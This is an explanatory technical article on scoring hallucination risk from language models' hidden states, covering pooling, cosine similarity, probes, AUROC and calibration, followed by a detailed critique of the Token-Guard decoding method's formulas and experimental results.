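# Scoring the hallucination risk of candidate text from a language model's hidden states

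## What is scored, and what a score can mean

A large language model continues a text one small piece at a time, and its output is usually fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers use "hallucination" for output that is false and also for output that a supplied source does not support. Many detection methods use only the visible output: the text itself, how probable the model rated it, or whether repeated answers agree. Other methods use the model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes while producing each word, and reduce them to a single number that a program can use to rank, flag or reject text.

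### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A decoding program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. A candidate is a token or short run of tokens that could come next but that the program has not yet accepted.

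The model typically has a few dozen layers between the input and those probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a series of additions. Each token starts as a vector. In each layer, an attention block adds information gathered from that token and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then adds an update computed from the result. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a large matrix to get one raw number per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the total of the results, so that the probabilities sum to one.

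The model's output probabilities are computed from a hidden state. All hidden-state scores are designed in the hope that the full vectors, including those from earlier layers, carry information about truth or support that the probabilities do not show. The vectors are large enough to hold such information. For Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, stored 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each for up to 96 tokens per answer. That is at most about 12.6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes, for one short answer.

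The hidden state that yields the probabilities for the next token belongs to the token before it. It exists before the program has chosen the next token, so a detector could raise an alarm before the bad text appears, as Salehmohamed and colleagues point out (they do not claim to have solved that problem). But it is also the same vector for every candidate. To get a vector specific to one candidate, the program has to append that candidate and run the model on it. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) defines its candidate vectors this way and scores text while the model is still producing it.

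The hidden states can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) feeds the source, the question and the finished answer to a second model, which writes nothing, and reads that model's hidden states. The method can therefore check answers from a commercial model whose internals only its company can see.

### From many vectors to one

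A fragment is a short run of tokens scored as one unit. The model produces one vector per token at each layer. Most scores take a single vector as input, and producing that vector from the fragment's token vectors is called pooling.

The cheapest option is to keep the last token's vector and drop the rest. The rationale, as *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) puts it, is that the final token can attend to all the tokens before it, so its hidden state may serve as an implicit summary. The plain average treats every token alike:

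$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Rathmayr and colleagues average over the answer's tokens only. They leave out the source and the question because a faithful and an unfaithful answer to the same question share those tokens.

A weighted average replaces $1/n$ with weights $w_i$ that sum to one. Token-Guard computes these weights by applying a softmax to the tokens' existing scores. Two tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would get weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, which only mildly favours the higher score. Other methods learn the weights from labelled examples. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 variants, including one that averages only over the tokens of named entities.

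How a detector combines information across tokens matters because errors are often small. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the final token, "02", may be wrong. In a plain average over twenty tokens, that token has a weight of one twentieth. The detector in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) avoids this dilution by computing features for each token and keeping the largest value of each feature across the answer. On long answers, it beat probes that read one fixed position and matched or beat averaging.

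### Two ways to get a number: cosines and probes

Once there is a vector, the simplest thing to do is to compare it with another one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, ignoring their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Let $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives $12 + 12 = 24$. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is $24/25 = 0.96$. The cosine between $a$ and $(-4, 3)$ is 0 because they are at right angles. It is 1 between $a$ and $(6, 8)$, which is $a$ doubled, and −1 between $a$ and $(-3, -4)$, which points in the opposite direction. The space containing the vectors being compared is often called a latent space.

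The cosine between a candidate and the prompt measures how closely their vectors align in direction. The formula includes no measure of truth, so whether the cosine is related to the candidate's correctness has to be tested by experiment.

A probe brings truth in through labels. It is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a label, say "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated", from hidden states. The standard version multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

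$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

With $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -0.5$ and $h = (1, 0.5)$, the sum is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, and $p$ is about 0.73. Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that best fit the labelled examples. Researchers mostly keep probes this simple on purpose. Rathmayr and colleagues argue that a probe with several layers of its own could compute the answer itself, so its success would reveal less about what the hidden states contain.

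Papers use "mean pooling" for two different procedures. Rathmayr and colleagues average the token vectors and score the average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for scoring each token and averaging the scores. The average weighted sum is the same either way, but the scores differ after the logistic function. Suppose a fragment has two tokens with sums of 6 and −2. Pooling first gives $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Scoring first gives 0.998 and 0.12, which average to 0.56. Taking the maximum of the token scores gives 0.998. A threshold chosen for one of these three methods will not work for the others.

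### False, or merely unsupported

Suppose a model must work from a source that reads, in full, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and opened in 1889." The model writes, "The Eiffel Tower is an iron structure." This sentence is true, but the source neither states nor implies it, so it is an error by the standard of source support but not by the standard of world facts.

The second standard is common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system retrieves documents and is supposed to answer from them. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's claim that a restaurant takes credit cards as a hallucination if the documents give no basis for it, even though the claim may well be true. It does this because models often get such details wrong and their built-in knowledge can be out of date, but it tags these spans separately for users who want to treat them differently. It also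 distinguishes text that conflicts with the source from text that has no basis in it, and reports that the baseless kind is much more common, so a detector that caught only contradictions would miss most of the marked hallucinations.

An output can also be supported by its source but false, if the source is wrong and the model repeats it. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, label an incorrect answer as faithful if it agrees with the supplied context. Obeso and colleagues instead check names, dates and citations against the web.

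Many definitions combine the two standards. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), for example, describes hallucination as text that departs from facts or contradicts the given context. That is fine as a description of the general problem, but a score needs a single target. Given the same vector, a probe that had learned world truth perfectly would be right to give the iron sentence a low risk, and one that had learned source support perfectly would be right to give it a high risk.

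Three collections of test cases come up again and again in this field:

- RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote for question answering, data-to-text writing and news summarization, in which human annotators marked every span the source does not support.
- HaluEval, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, contains 35,000 samples: 30,000 built around wrong versions that ChatGPT wrote on request, and 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people labelled.
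- HaluBench, which Ravi and colleagues built, contains about 15,000 sets of context, question and answer from six datasets, including parts of RAGTruth and HaluEval, and in the other four GPT-4o altered correct answers to make unfaithful ones.

Made-to-order errors are convenient, though they can differ from natural ones in ways that give them away.

### Three things to do with a score

A risk score rises as text looks more likely to be a hallucination, while a reliability score falls. The names used in the literature don't reliably show which kind a score is. For example, what Token-Guard calls a hallucination score is a reliability score. Either kind of score might serve three different purposes.

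A score can rank finished answers to different questions by their risk of hallucination. This is the most widely studied use, and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets for it. Each detector gives each complete answer one number, and an operator might send the riskiest answers to a person for checking.

A score can flag individual spans of a text. A long legal answer may mix real cases with invented ones, so a single score for the whole answer does not help a reader much. Obeso and colleagues compute a probability of hallucination for each token as it appears, and score a name or date by the highest probability among its tokens. For this use, the scores have to be high in the right places, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which text is highlighted.

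A score can also be used during generation to choose among candidate continuations of the same text. Anything the candidates have in common then does not affect the comparison. There is also less evidence to use, because the rest of the sentence does not exist yet. After "The tower is made of", the candidates "iron" and "the" are not true or false by themselves. If no candidate is good, even a perfect score can only identify the least bad one.

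### Ranking well and being right about the risk

The usual measure for the first job is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a hallucinated answer, ranks above a randomly chosen negative one (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026, *PARALLAX*).

| Answer | Risk score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | hallucinated |
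| B | 0.7 | correct |
| C | 0.6 | hallucinated |
| D | 0.3 | correct |
| E | 0.2 | correct |

Two hallucinated answers (A and C) and three correct ones (B, D and E) make six pairs. A scores above B, D and E. C scores above D and E but below B. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

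A high AUROC does not show that a score can do the other two jobs. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tests whether probes trained on Hindi or English still work on a mixture of the two. On the mixed text, probes that read the last token of the finished answer reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, and probes that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, still reached 0.88 to 0.95. The models got very few of these questions right, under 1% in one case, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical for every answer the model might go on to give, so a score computed from it can help predict which questions the model will get wrong but cannot help choose between two answers to the same question.

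A good ranking also does not mean that the scores are correct as probabilities. Dividing every score in the table by ten leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 5/6, but the scores then add up to 0.27 expected hallucinations among the five answers, when there are two. Agreement between the stated risk and the observed error rate is called calibration, which AUROC does not measure.

AUROC also does not depend on how common hallucinations are, although the share of flags that are correct does. If a threshold catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones, then among 1,000 answers of which 350 are hallucinated, it raises 280 justified flags and 130 false ones, so about two flags in three are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are hallucinated, the same detector raises 80 justified flags and 180 false ones, so more than two in three are wrong. Rathmayr and colleagues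 report a real case of this sensitivity to the hallucination rate. Their probes rank RAGTruth answers well, with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, and the probabilities they output are usable on the full test set, where 34.9% of answers are hallucinated, but become less accurate on subsets with a different rate.

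## How Token-Guard scores tokens and fragments

Token-Guard uses its scores to decide which candidates stay in the answer. It checks single tokens as the model proposes them, then fragments built from consecutive accepted tokens, then the whole answer. Zhu and colleagues train no probe and use no examples labelled true or false. The scores are weighted sums of quantities mostly derived from what the language model already computes, chiefly cosines between hidden states. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights and cut-offs by searching for settings that gave good benchmark answers without too much computation.

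Before any scoring, a prompt instructs the model to rely on the supplied text and to answer in a fixed format. On some datasets, it also specifies a refusal sentence for questions the text does not answer.

### The token score

At each step the model proposes several candidate tokens. The program reads each candidate's hidden state $h_a$ at the penultimate layer, the last but one. It also keeps a running average $\bar{h}$ of the states of the tokens it has already accepted. The candidate's score is

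$$F(a) = 0.6\,\cos(h_a, \bar{h}) + 0.4\,P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability the model assigns to the candidate. A candidate with a cosine of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3 gets $0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60$. Candidates pass if they score at least 0.4. The first token of the answer has no accepted tokens before it, so the program compares it with the average state of the input tokens instead.

From the second token on, the average covers only the model's own output. The source still influences the hidden states because it is in the model's context, but the cosine no longer compares tokens with it directly. If an answer opens with a mistake, the cosine compares later tokens with an average that includes that mistake.

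In the main text's formula, a high "hallucination score" means that a token is safe, despite the name. The appendix by Zhu and colleagues uses the same symbol for the likelihood that a token is factually incorrect, and its proofs lower the probability of tokens with high scores. Combining the appendix's rule with the main text's formula would therefore penalise the most probable and most on-topic tokens.

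The rule for choosing among the candidates that pass is also unclear. As printed, it maximises a quantity that is 1 for every passing candidate and 0 for the rest, so all the passing candidates tie. It is probably meant to pick the passing candidate with the highest score.

The cut-off is easier to judge after some rearranging. A candidate passes if

$$\cos(h_a, \bar{h}) \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\,(1 - P(a))$$

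A token with a probability of 0.5 needs a cosine of only 0.33 to pass. At a probability of 0.9 it needs only 0.07, so an incorrect token with high probability will pass almost automatically. At a cosine of 0.67, the cosine part alone contributes $0.6 \times 0.67 = 0.402$, which is enough for a token of near-zero probability to pass.

Very improbable tokens will rarely be candidates, because Token-Guard samples at a temperature of 0.4, which increases the ratios between probabilities. A token fifty times less likely than the most likely token becomes about 17,700 times less likely. The weak cut-off matters more for plausible wrong tokens, such as a date or a name with a probability of 5 or 10%.

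### How alike hidden states are to begin with

How demanding the 0.67 requirement is depends on the model. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random ones would be 0. In many models it is far higher because the states lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found anisotropy in the early models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine close to 1.

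Newer models vary widely. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at each layer of 21 models from five families. The average exceeded 0.85 at middle depth in every model. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) has figures for code models at all layers, and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) has figures for pairs of unrelated questions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, fed 10,000 Wikipedia passages to three models and compared the final tokens' states across passages.

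| Model | Hidden states compared | Average cosine | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | random pairs, middle layers | about 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| Several Qwen-family models | unrelated questions | above 0.90 | *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | random pairs, layer with the lowest value | 0.84 | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |
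| CodeLlama | random pairs, layer with the lowest value | 0.74 | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |
| Pythia-6.9B | final tokens of different passages | about 0.8 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Mistral-7B | final tokens of different passages | about 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | final tokens of different passages | about 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |

Token-Guard's main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, whose families are at opposite ends of this table. The 0.99 for Qwen3 probably overstates the similarity between the hidden states Token-Guard compares, because Token-Guard uses the second-to-last layer and Qwen3's average cosine drops sharply over the final two layers. The Llama figure probably understates the similarity, because it was measured between different passages, whereas Token-Guard compares tokens within one text. Hidden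 states from the same prompt share context, and Schulte and Rügamer cite earlier work in which the similarity between such states in Llama rose from layer to layer.

Token-Guard also compares each candidate with an average, and that raises the cosine further. Suppose that all states have the same length and that every pair has cosine $c$. Then the cosine between a new state and the average of $n$ earlier ones is

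$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{c}$ as the text gets longer. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each token and keeps the direction they all share. With $c = 0.74$, the lowest value for CodeLlama, a typical token ends up with a cosine of about 0.86 and passes whatever its probability. A pairwise cosine of 0.45 is already enough to reach 0.67 in a long answer. With $c = 0.2$, the limit is about 0.45, and a typical token would need a probability of about a third to pass. So the same cut-off could reject a fair number of tokens in one model and none at all in another.

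In a strongly anisotropic model, the cosine hardly affects the choice between candidates either. If all the candidates have cosines between 0.97 and 0.99, the cosine part of their scores differs by at most 0.012, which a 0.03 difference in probability can offset. Token-Guard would then accept every candidate and almost always pick the most probable token, as greedy decoding does without using hidden states to score candidates.

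Researchers often correct these cosines for the similarity that even unrelated hidden states share. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* subtracts the average state from every state before comparing them. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* subtracts $\mu$, the cosine between unrelated questions, from the raw cosine and divides the result by $1 - \mu$, so with $\mu = 0.90$, a raw cosine of 0.93 becomes 0.3. Token-Guard's formula includes neither correction.

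A few entries of the vector can also dominate the cosine. In a test of BERT, GPT-2 and two other early models, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the average cosine into the contributions of the vector's 768 entries. In one layer, a single entry accounted for 88% of it. When this happens, two states can have a high cosine even if nearly all their other entries differ. Cosines can also vary between models of the same family. For the words of "Cambridge is a beautiful city", *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) found cosines above 0.90 in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 but not in the two larger ones.

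### What closeness can and cannot say about truth

Closeness to earlier text has some value as a signal. If the model drifts to another subject or produces garbage, the new states may well point in a different direction from the earlier ones. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the hidden states of the same token in different contexts in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The deeper the layer, the more closely the distance between two such states tracked the difference between the model's next-token predictions. Closeness in later layers therefore reflects similar contexts and similar predictions, which a false sentence and its true counterpart can easily share.

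Viswanathan and colleagues, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), compared normal prompts with versions that had their tokens shuffled. According to *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025), they found that shuffling raised cosine similarity. This complicates the idea that closeness shows coherence, since scrambled text makes less sense and contains no claims that could be true.

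Choosing between two answers that both fit the text is harder. Zhu and colleagues print a football report in which Frank Gore ran for 148 yards in the first half "and scored on a 61-yard run". The question is how many yards Gore scored in the first half, and the reference answer is 61. Two rival decoding methods produced 148, while Token-Guard produced the correct answer. But both numbers are on topic and come from the same sentence, so it is hard to see why the correct one should be closer to the earlier text. Token-Guard failed on another question, about the least prominent religion in Greater Manchester. Its output was "Buddhist", although the passage lists Buddhists at 0.2% and Sikhs at 0.1%. The correct answer depends on comparing those two percentages, which a cosine with the average of earlier states does not do.

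Some combination of the vector's entries might still separate supported numbers from unsupported ones, and a probe could learn that combination. Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so a small but informative difference barely affects the result among thousands of others.

A method from 2022 used nearly the same ingredients with the opposite sign. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) scores each candidate $v$ by

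$$(1-\alpha)\,P(v) - \alpha \max_j \cos(h_v, h_j)$$

where $h_j$ are the states of the earlier tokens. It subtracts the similarity because models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and a repeated word has a state very like the earlier one. Say that a repeated word has a cosine of 0.95 and a probability of 0.2, and a new word has 0.6 and 0.5 (and ignore the difference between the maximum and the average). Token-Guard scores the repetition at 0.65 and the new word at 0.56. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the older method gives −0.49 and −0.16 and picks the new word. Both designs could be partly right, because a token can be too far from the text or too close to it. But Token-Guard's formula puts no upper limit on how much closeness is good.

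### From tokens to fragments

Consecutive tokens that pass the check form a fragment. Token-Guard first pools their hidden states into one vector $H$, using the softmax weights described earlier. Accepted tokens score between 0.4 and 1, so the best token can get at most $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$ times the weight of the worst. (The experimental settings include a "softmax temperature" of 0.3. If that applies to these weights, which the printed formula does not show, the maximum ratio is about 7.4.)

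The fragment score has three parts:

$$F(C) = 0.5\,T + 0.3\,S + 0.2\,A$$

$T$ is the average of the token scores, with the same softmax weights. $A$ is the cosine between $H$ and a vector for the whole input. $S$ measures how smoothly the hidden states change from each token to the next:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \|h_i - h_{i+1}\|$$

Since $T$ is 60% cosine similarity and 40% probability, the fragment's full score is 30% closeness to the model's own earlier output, 30% smoothness within the fragment, 20% probability and 20% closeness to the input. Only the last component directly compares the fragment with the input, and it does so by comparing two averages.

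The smoothness formula cannot work on raw hidden states because longer vectors lower the score even when their directions stay the same. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.96 and are 1.41 apart, so $S$ is −0.41. For $(30, 40)$ and $(40, 30)$, which point in the same two directions, the distance is 14.1 and $S$ is −13.1. The other parts of the fragment score add up to at most 0.7, so any fragment whose neighbouring states are on average more than 1.5 apart falls below 0.55, Token-Guard's cutoff for discarding fragments. Schulte and Rügamer found that hidden states get longer from layer to layer in Llama, Mistral and Pythia. Token-Guard reads a late layer, so without scaling it would very probably discard nearly every fragment.

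The formula is probably meant to use states scaled to length 1. The distance between two scaled states is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, which is 0.28 for a cosine of 0.96 and 1 for a cosine of 0.5. $S$ then runs from −1 to 1 and becomes another measure of cosine similarity, between neighbouring states. Scaling would also remove a source of noise. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* reports that differences in length contributed strongly to the distances between states of different tokens but had little to do with whether the model's predictions were similar. The formula is still undefined for a fragment of one token, because $n - 1$ is zero.

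Whether smoothness should count in a text's favour is debatable. Abrupt changes may indicate hallucinations or breaks in logic, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but a correct answer often consists of a specific word after a generic one, such as a year after a preposition, and that change is also abrupt.

Token-Guard accepts fragments that score 0.75 or more, discards those below 0.55, and tries to repair the rest. An appendix gives a method for deriving these cut-offs from the token cut-off of 0.4, but the method produces 0.42 to 0.44 for the upper cut-off and 0.34 to 0.37 for the lower one. To reach 0.75, one of the method's constants would have to be 1.75, but its stated range is 0.1 to 0.2.

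### One fragment, worked through

This example reuses the source "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and opened in 1889." The model writes that the tower "opened in July 1889". The source gives no month, so "July" is unsupported. The cosines, probabilities and distances below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Cosine | Probability | Token score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
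| opened | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| July | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 1889 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

"July" passes the token check even though the model gave it a probability of only 5%. The weighted token score $T$ is 0.72, slightly above the plain average of 0.70, because the weights favour higher-scoring tokens. This weighting is questionable in an error detector because it gives less weight to the token that most needs scrutiny.

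Let the distances between neighbouring states, after scaling, be 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. They average 0.5, so $S = 0.5$. Let the cosine with the input be 0.8. The fragment scores

$$0.5 \times 0.72 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.67$$

and goes to repair.

The program selects the token with the lowest score, "July", and one neighbour on each side. The model then rewrites these three tokens, "in July 1889", given the surrounding text and the fragment vector $H$. (Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they feed a vector to a model that reads tokens.) Suppose the rewrite is "in 1889", and the year now has a cosine of 0.85 and a probability of 0.80. The year's token score rises to 0.83 and $T$ to 0.82. With distances of 0.4 and 0.3, $S$ is 0.65. With an input cosine of 0.85, the fragment's score reaches 0.775, and Token-Guard accepts it.

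Now suppose the model had written "in 1899" instead, with the same cosines and distances but half the probability for the year, 0.40. The year's token score is then 0.67, $T$ is 0.77, and the fragment scores 0.751, which Token-Guard also accepts. Halving the probability of the one word that decides whether the sentence is true lowered the fragment score by only 0.024. With other invented numbers the fragment would have failed, so the example can't show how often such fragments pass.

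Token-Guard tries up to three times to repair a fragment and discards it if it still scores below 0.75. Meanwhile, it keeps the stored hidden states of later fragments to avoid generating the rest of the answer again. Those states were computed with the old wording as context, so any score that uses them after a repair is slightly out of date.

Token-Guard's stated aim is to catch errors before they spread, but in the published pseudocode, the loop over single tokens runs to the end of the answer before the loop over fragments begins. If the program works that way, only the token check can stop an error early. A wrong date that passes the token check, for example, would go undetected until fragments are scored, after the model has written everything that depends on it.

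### The whole-answer score

In the last stage, Token-Guard assembles accepted fragments into candidate answers, which Zhu and colleagues call chains. It groups fragments by their vocabulary, using word-frequency statistics and a standard clustering algorithm, and takes the chain nearest the centre of each group. It can reorder the fragments. It then gives each chain a factual score and a logical score.

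The factual score combines the scores of the chain's $K$ fragments:

$$F_{\text{fact}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F(C_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{\|f_k\|\,E_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|f_j\|\,E_j}$$

Here $f_k$ is the vector of token scores in fragment $k$. Its norm $\|f_k\|$ grows with the number of tokens, so longer fragments count for more. If all token scores are equal, a four-token fragment weighs twice as much as a single token. $E_k$ is a "knowledge-verification score" that compares the fragment with relevant knowledge sources. It is the only part of the method that seems to check facts directly, but the paper gives no formula for it.

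Even a perfect $E_k$ would have limited influence, because it affects the factual score only through the weights, which always sum to one. It can shift weight from one fragment to another, but it can't be used to detect that the whole answer lacks support. Multiplying every $E_k$ by the same number leaves the factual score unchanged, so an answer whose fragments all have an evidence score of 0.1 gets the same factual score as an otherwise identical answer whose fragments all have 0.9.

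The formula also has an arithmetic error. The weights sum to one, so the weighted sum is already an average, but the factor $1/K$ then divides it by the number of fragments. Since no fragment can score above 1, the factual score cannot exceed $1/K$, which is 0.2 with five fragments.

The logical score is again a measure of similarity, this time between neighbouring fragments. For each pair, the program multiplies the cosine of the fragments' vectors by a second similarity, which it computes from the tokens' input embeddings (their vectors before the first layer) and rescales to lie between 0 and 1. It then averages the products over the pairs. Because the score doesn't measure logical validity, two fragments that say nearly the same thing score close to 1, while a premise followed by a surprising but valid conclusion could score lower.

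A "soft minimum" combines the two:

$$F_{\text{global}} = \frac{F_{\text{fact}}\,F_{\text{logic}}}{F_{\text{fact}} + F_{\text{logic}} - F_{\text{fact}}\,F_{\text{logic}}}$$

For scores between 0 and 1, the result is never larger than the smaller of the two. Token-Guard accepts a chain if its score reaches 0.7, but the printed formulas, taken literally, never accept any answer. A chain of five fragments can score at most 0.2, and a chain of two at most 0.5. A single fragment could reach 0.7 on the factual side, but the formula for its logical score divides by $K - 1$, which is zero.

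Without the extra $1/K$, the test makes sense and is fairly strict. If both scores are equal, each must be at least 0.82. If every fragment just meets its cut-off of 0.75, the logical score must be at least 0.91.

When a chain fails, Token-Guard adjusts one of the fragment cut-offs by 0.1 and returns to the fragment stage. If the factual score is low and the logical score is high, it raises the upper cut-off from 0.75 to 0.85, so fewer fragments get through unrepaired. In the reverse case, it lowers the discard cut-off from 0.55 to 0.45 and repairs fragments it would otherwise have discarded. The text allows two such rounds, but the pseudocode uses a limit of three. After that, the program returns "cannot answer". It also returns this immediately if the factual and logical scores are both below 0.5. With the extra $1/K$, every chain of three or more fragments has a factual score below 0.5,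 so whether the program stops immediately would depend only on the logical score.

Token-Guard returned answers in the published experiments, so the program that ran them must differ from the printed formulas. It may well scale the hidden states and leave out the second division, but the formulas alone do not show which corrections it makes. The paper and Zhu and colleagues' conference slides link to code under different account names.

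## What Token-Guard's experiments show

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Token-Guard helps a model answer questions about a supplied passage. They used seven sets of questions from the six datasets in HaluBench: RAGTruth, HaluEval, FinanceBench (financial documents), CovidQA and PubMedQA (medical research), and the history and American football parts of DROP. DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic.

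The main experiments tested Token-Guard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and compared it with plain decoding and four other methods on the same models. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and tree-of-thought has it explore several lines of reasoning. Guided decoding has the model evaluate its own steps and keeps the better ones. Predictive decoding looks ahead at possible continuations before choosing the next step.

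The main measure, F1, counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer} + \text{words in reference}}$$

The tables multiply this by 100. Exact match, the second measure, is the share of answers that are identical to the reference after some clean-up. The averages over the seven sets are:

| Method | Llama F1 | Llama exact match | Qwen F1 | Qwen exact match |
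|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 28.29 | 0.15 | 44.25 | 0.22 |
| Predictive decoding | 24.43 | 0.10 | 23.67 | 0.01 |
| Tree-of-thought | 33.33 | 0.15 | 45.12 | 0.21 |
| Chain-of-thought | 34.63 | 0.18 | 45.10 | 0.23 |
| Guided decoding | 34.73 | 0.16 | 45.79 | 0.26 |
| Token-Guard | 51.03 | 0.29 | 53.98 | 0.35 |

Token-Guard has the best F1 on all seven sets with both models. The paper reports "relative improvements of up to 16.3%" over the strongest baseline, but 16.3 is the difference in points between Token-Guard's 51.03 and the baseline's 34.73. The relative improvement is 47%, so the paper understates its main result. With Qwen, the lead is 8.2 points, or 18%.

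The lead varies a lot. With Llama, it is 21.7 points on RAGTruth and 21.1 on HaluEval, but only 3.9 on CovidQA. Zhu and colleagues write that the gains were largest on tasks with several reasoning steps, such as the football questions, but with Llama the lead on those questions is 8.9 points, the sixth largest of the seven.

The paper gives no error bars and does not state how many questions each set contained. Apart from FinanceBench, the sets may have had 50 questions each, since every exact-match score for Llama on them in the main results is a multiple of 0.02. A few scores in a later table don't fit this pattern. If there were 50, Token-Guard's lead over chain-of-thought on football, 0.44 against 0.34, amounts to five questions and could easily be chance. Token-Guard also ranked first on F1 in all fourteen comparisons, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

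### What word overlap rewards

F1 measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, not whether the answer is true or supported. In the earlier example of the source about the Eiffel Tower, if the reference answer is "It opened in 1889", the false answer "It opened in 1899" shares three of its four words with the reference and scores $6/8 = 0.75$. The correct answer "1889" scores only $2/5 = 0.40$.

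Another problem is that F1 can give a refusal the same score as an invented number, as it did on the football question about Frank Gore. The reference is "61", and Token-Guard's correct answer got an F1 of 66.67, which is what a two-word answer such as "61 yards" would get. The two methods that answered 148 got zero. Plain decoding, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought also got zero, after replying that the passage did not give enough information. That reply is unhelpful and wrong about the passage, but a measure of hallucination should treat it differently from a confident answer of 148 because it does not invent a number. Token-Guard can also return "cannot answer", and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often it does.

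Exact match is better evidence on questions with short answers, because a wrong number cannot match. Token-Guard nearly doubled exact match with Llama, and raised it from 0.39 to 0.66 on football questions with Qwen. Exact match still depends on format, since "61 yards" does not match "61". Token-Guard also had a lower exact match score than a rival method in two of the fourteen comparisons. On HaluEval with Qwen, it scored 0.51 and guided decoding scored 0.62, although Token-Guard had the higher F1.

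On RAGTruth and PubMedQA, exact match is close to zero for every method. In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the long, flexible reference answers, but it means that the results on these two sets depend on word overlap. They also credit Token-Guard with reducing "the frequency of generated inaccuracies" on PubMedQA, although they didn't count inaccuracies there. Each PubMedQA question has a yes, no or maybe verdict, so they could easily have reported how often the verdict was right.

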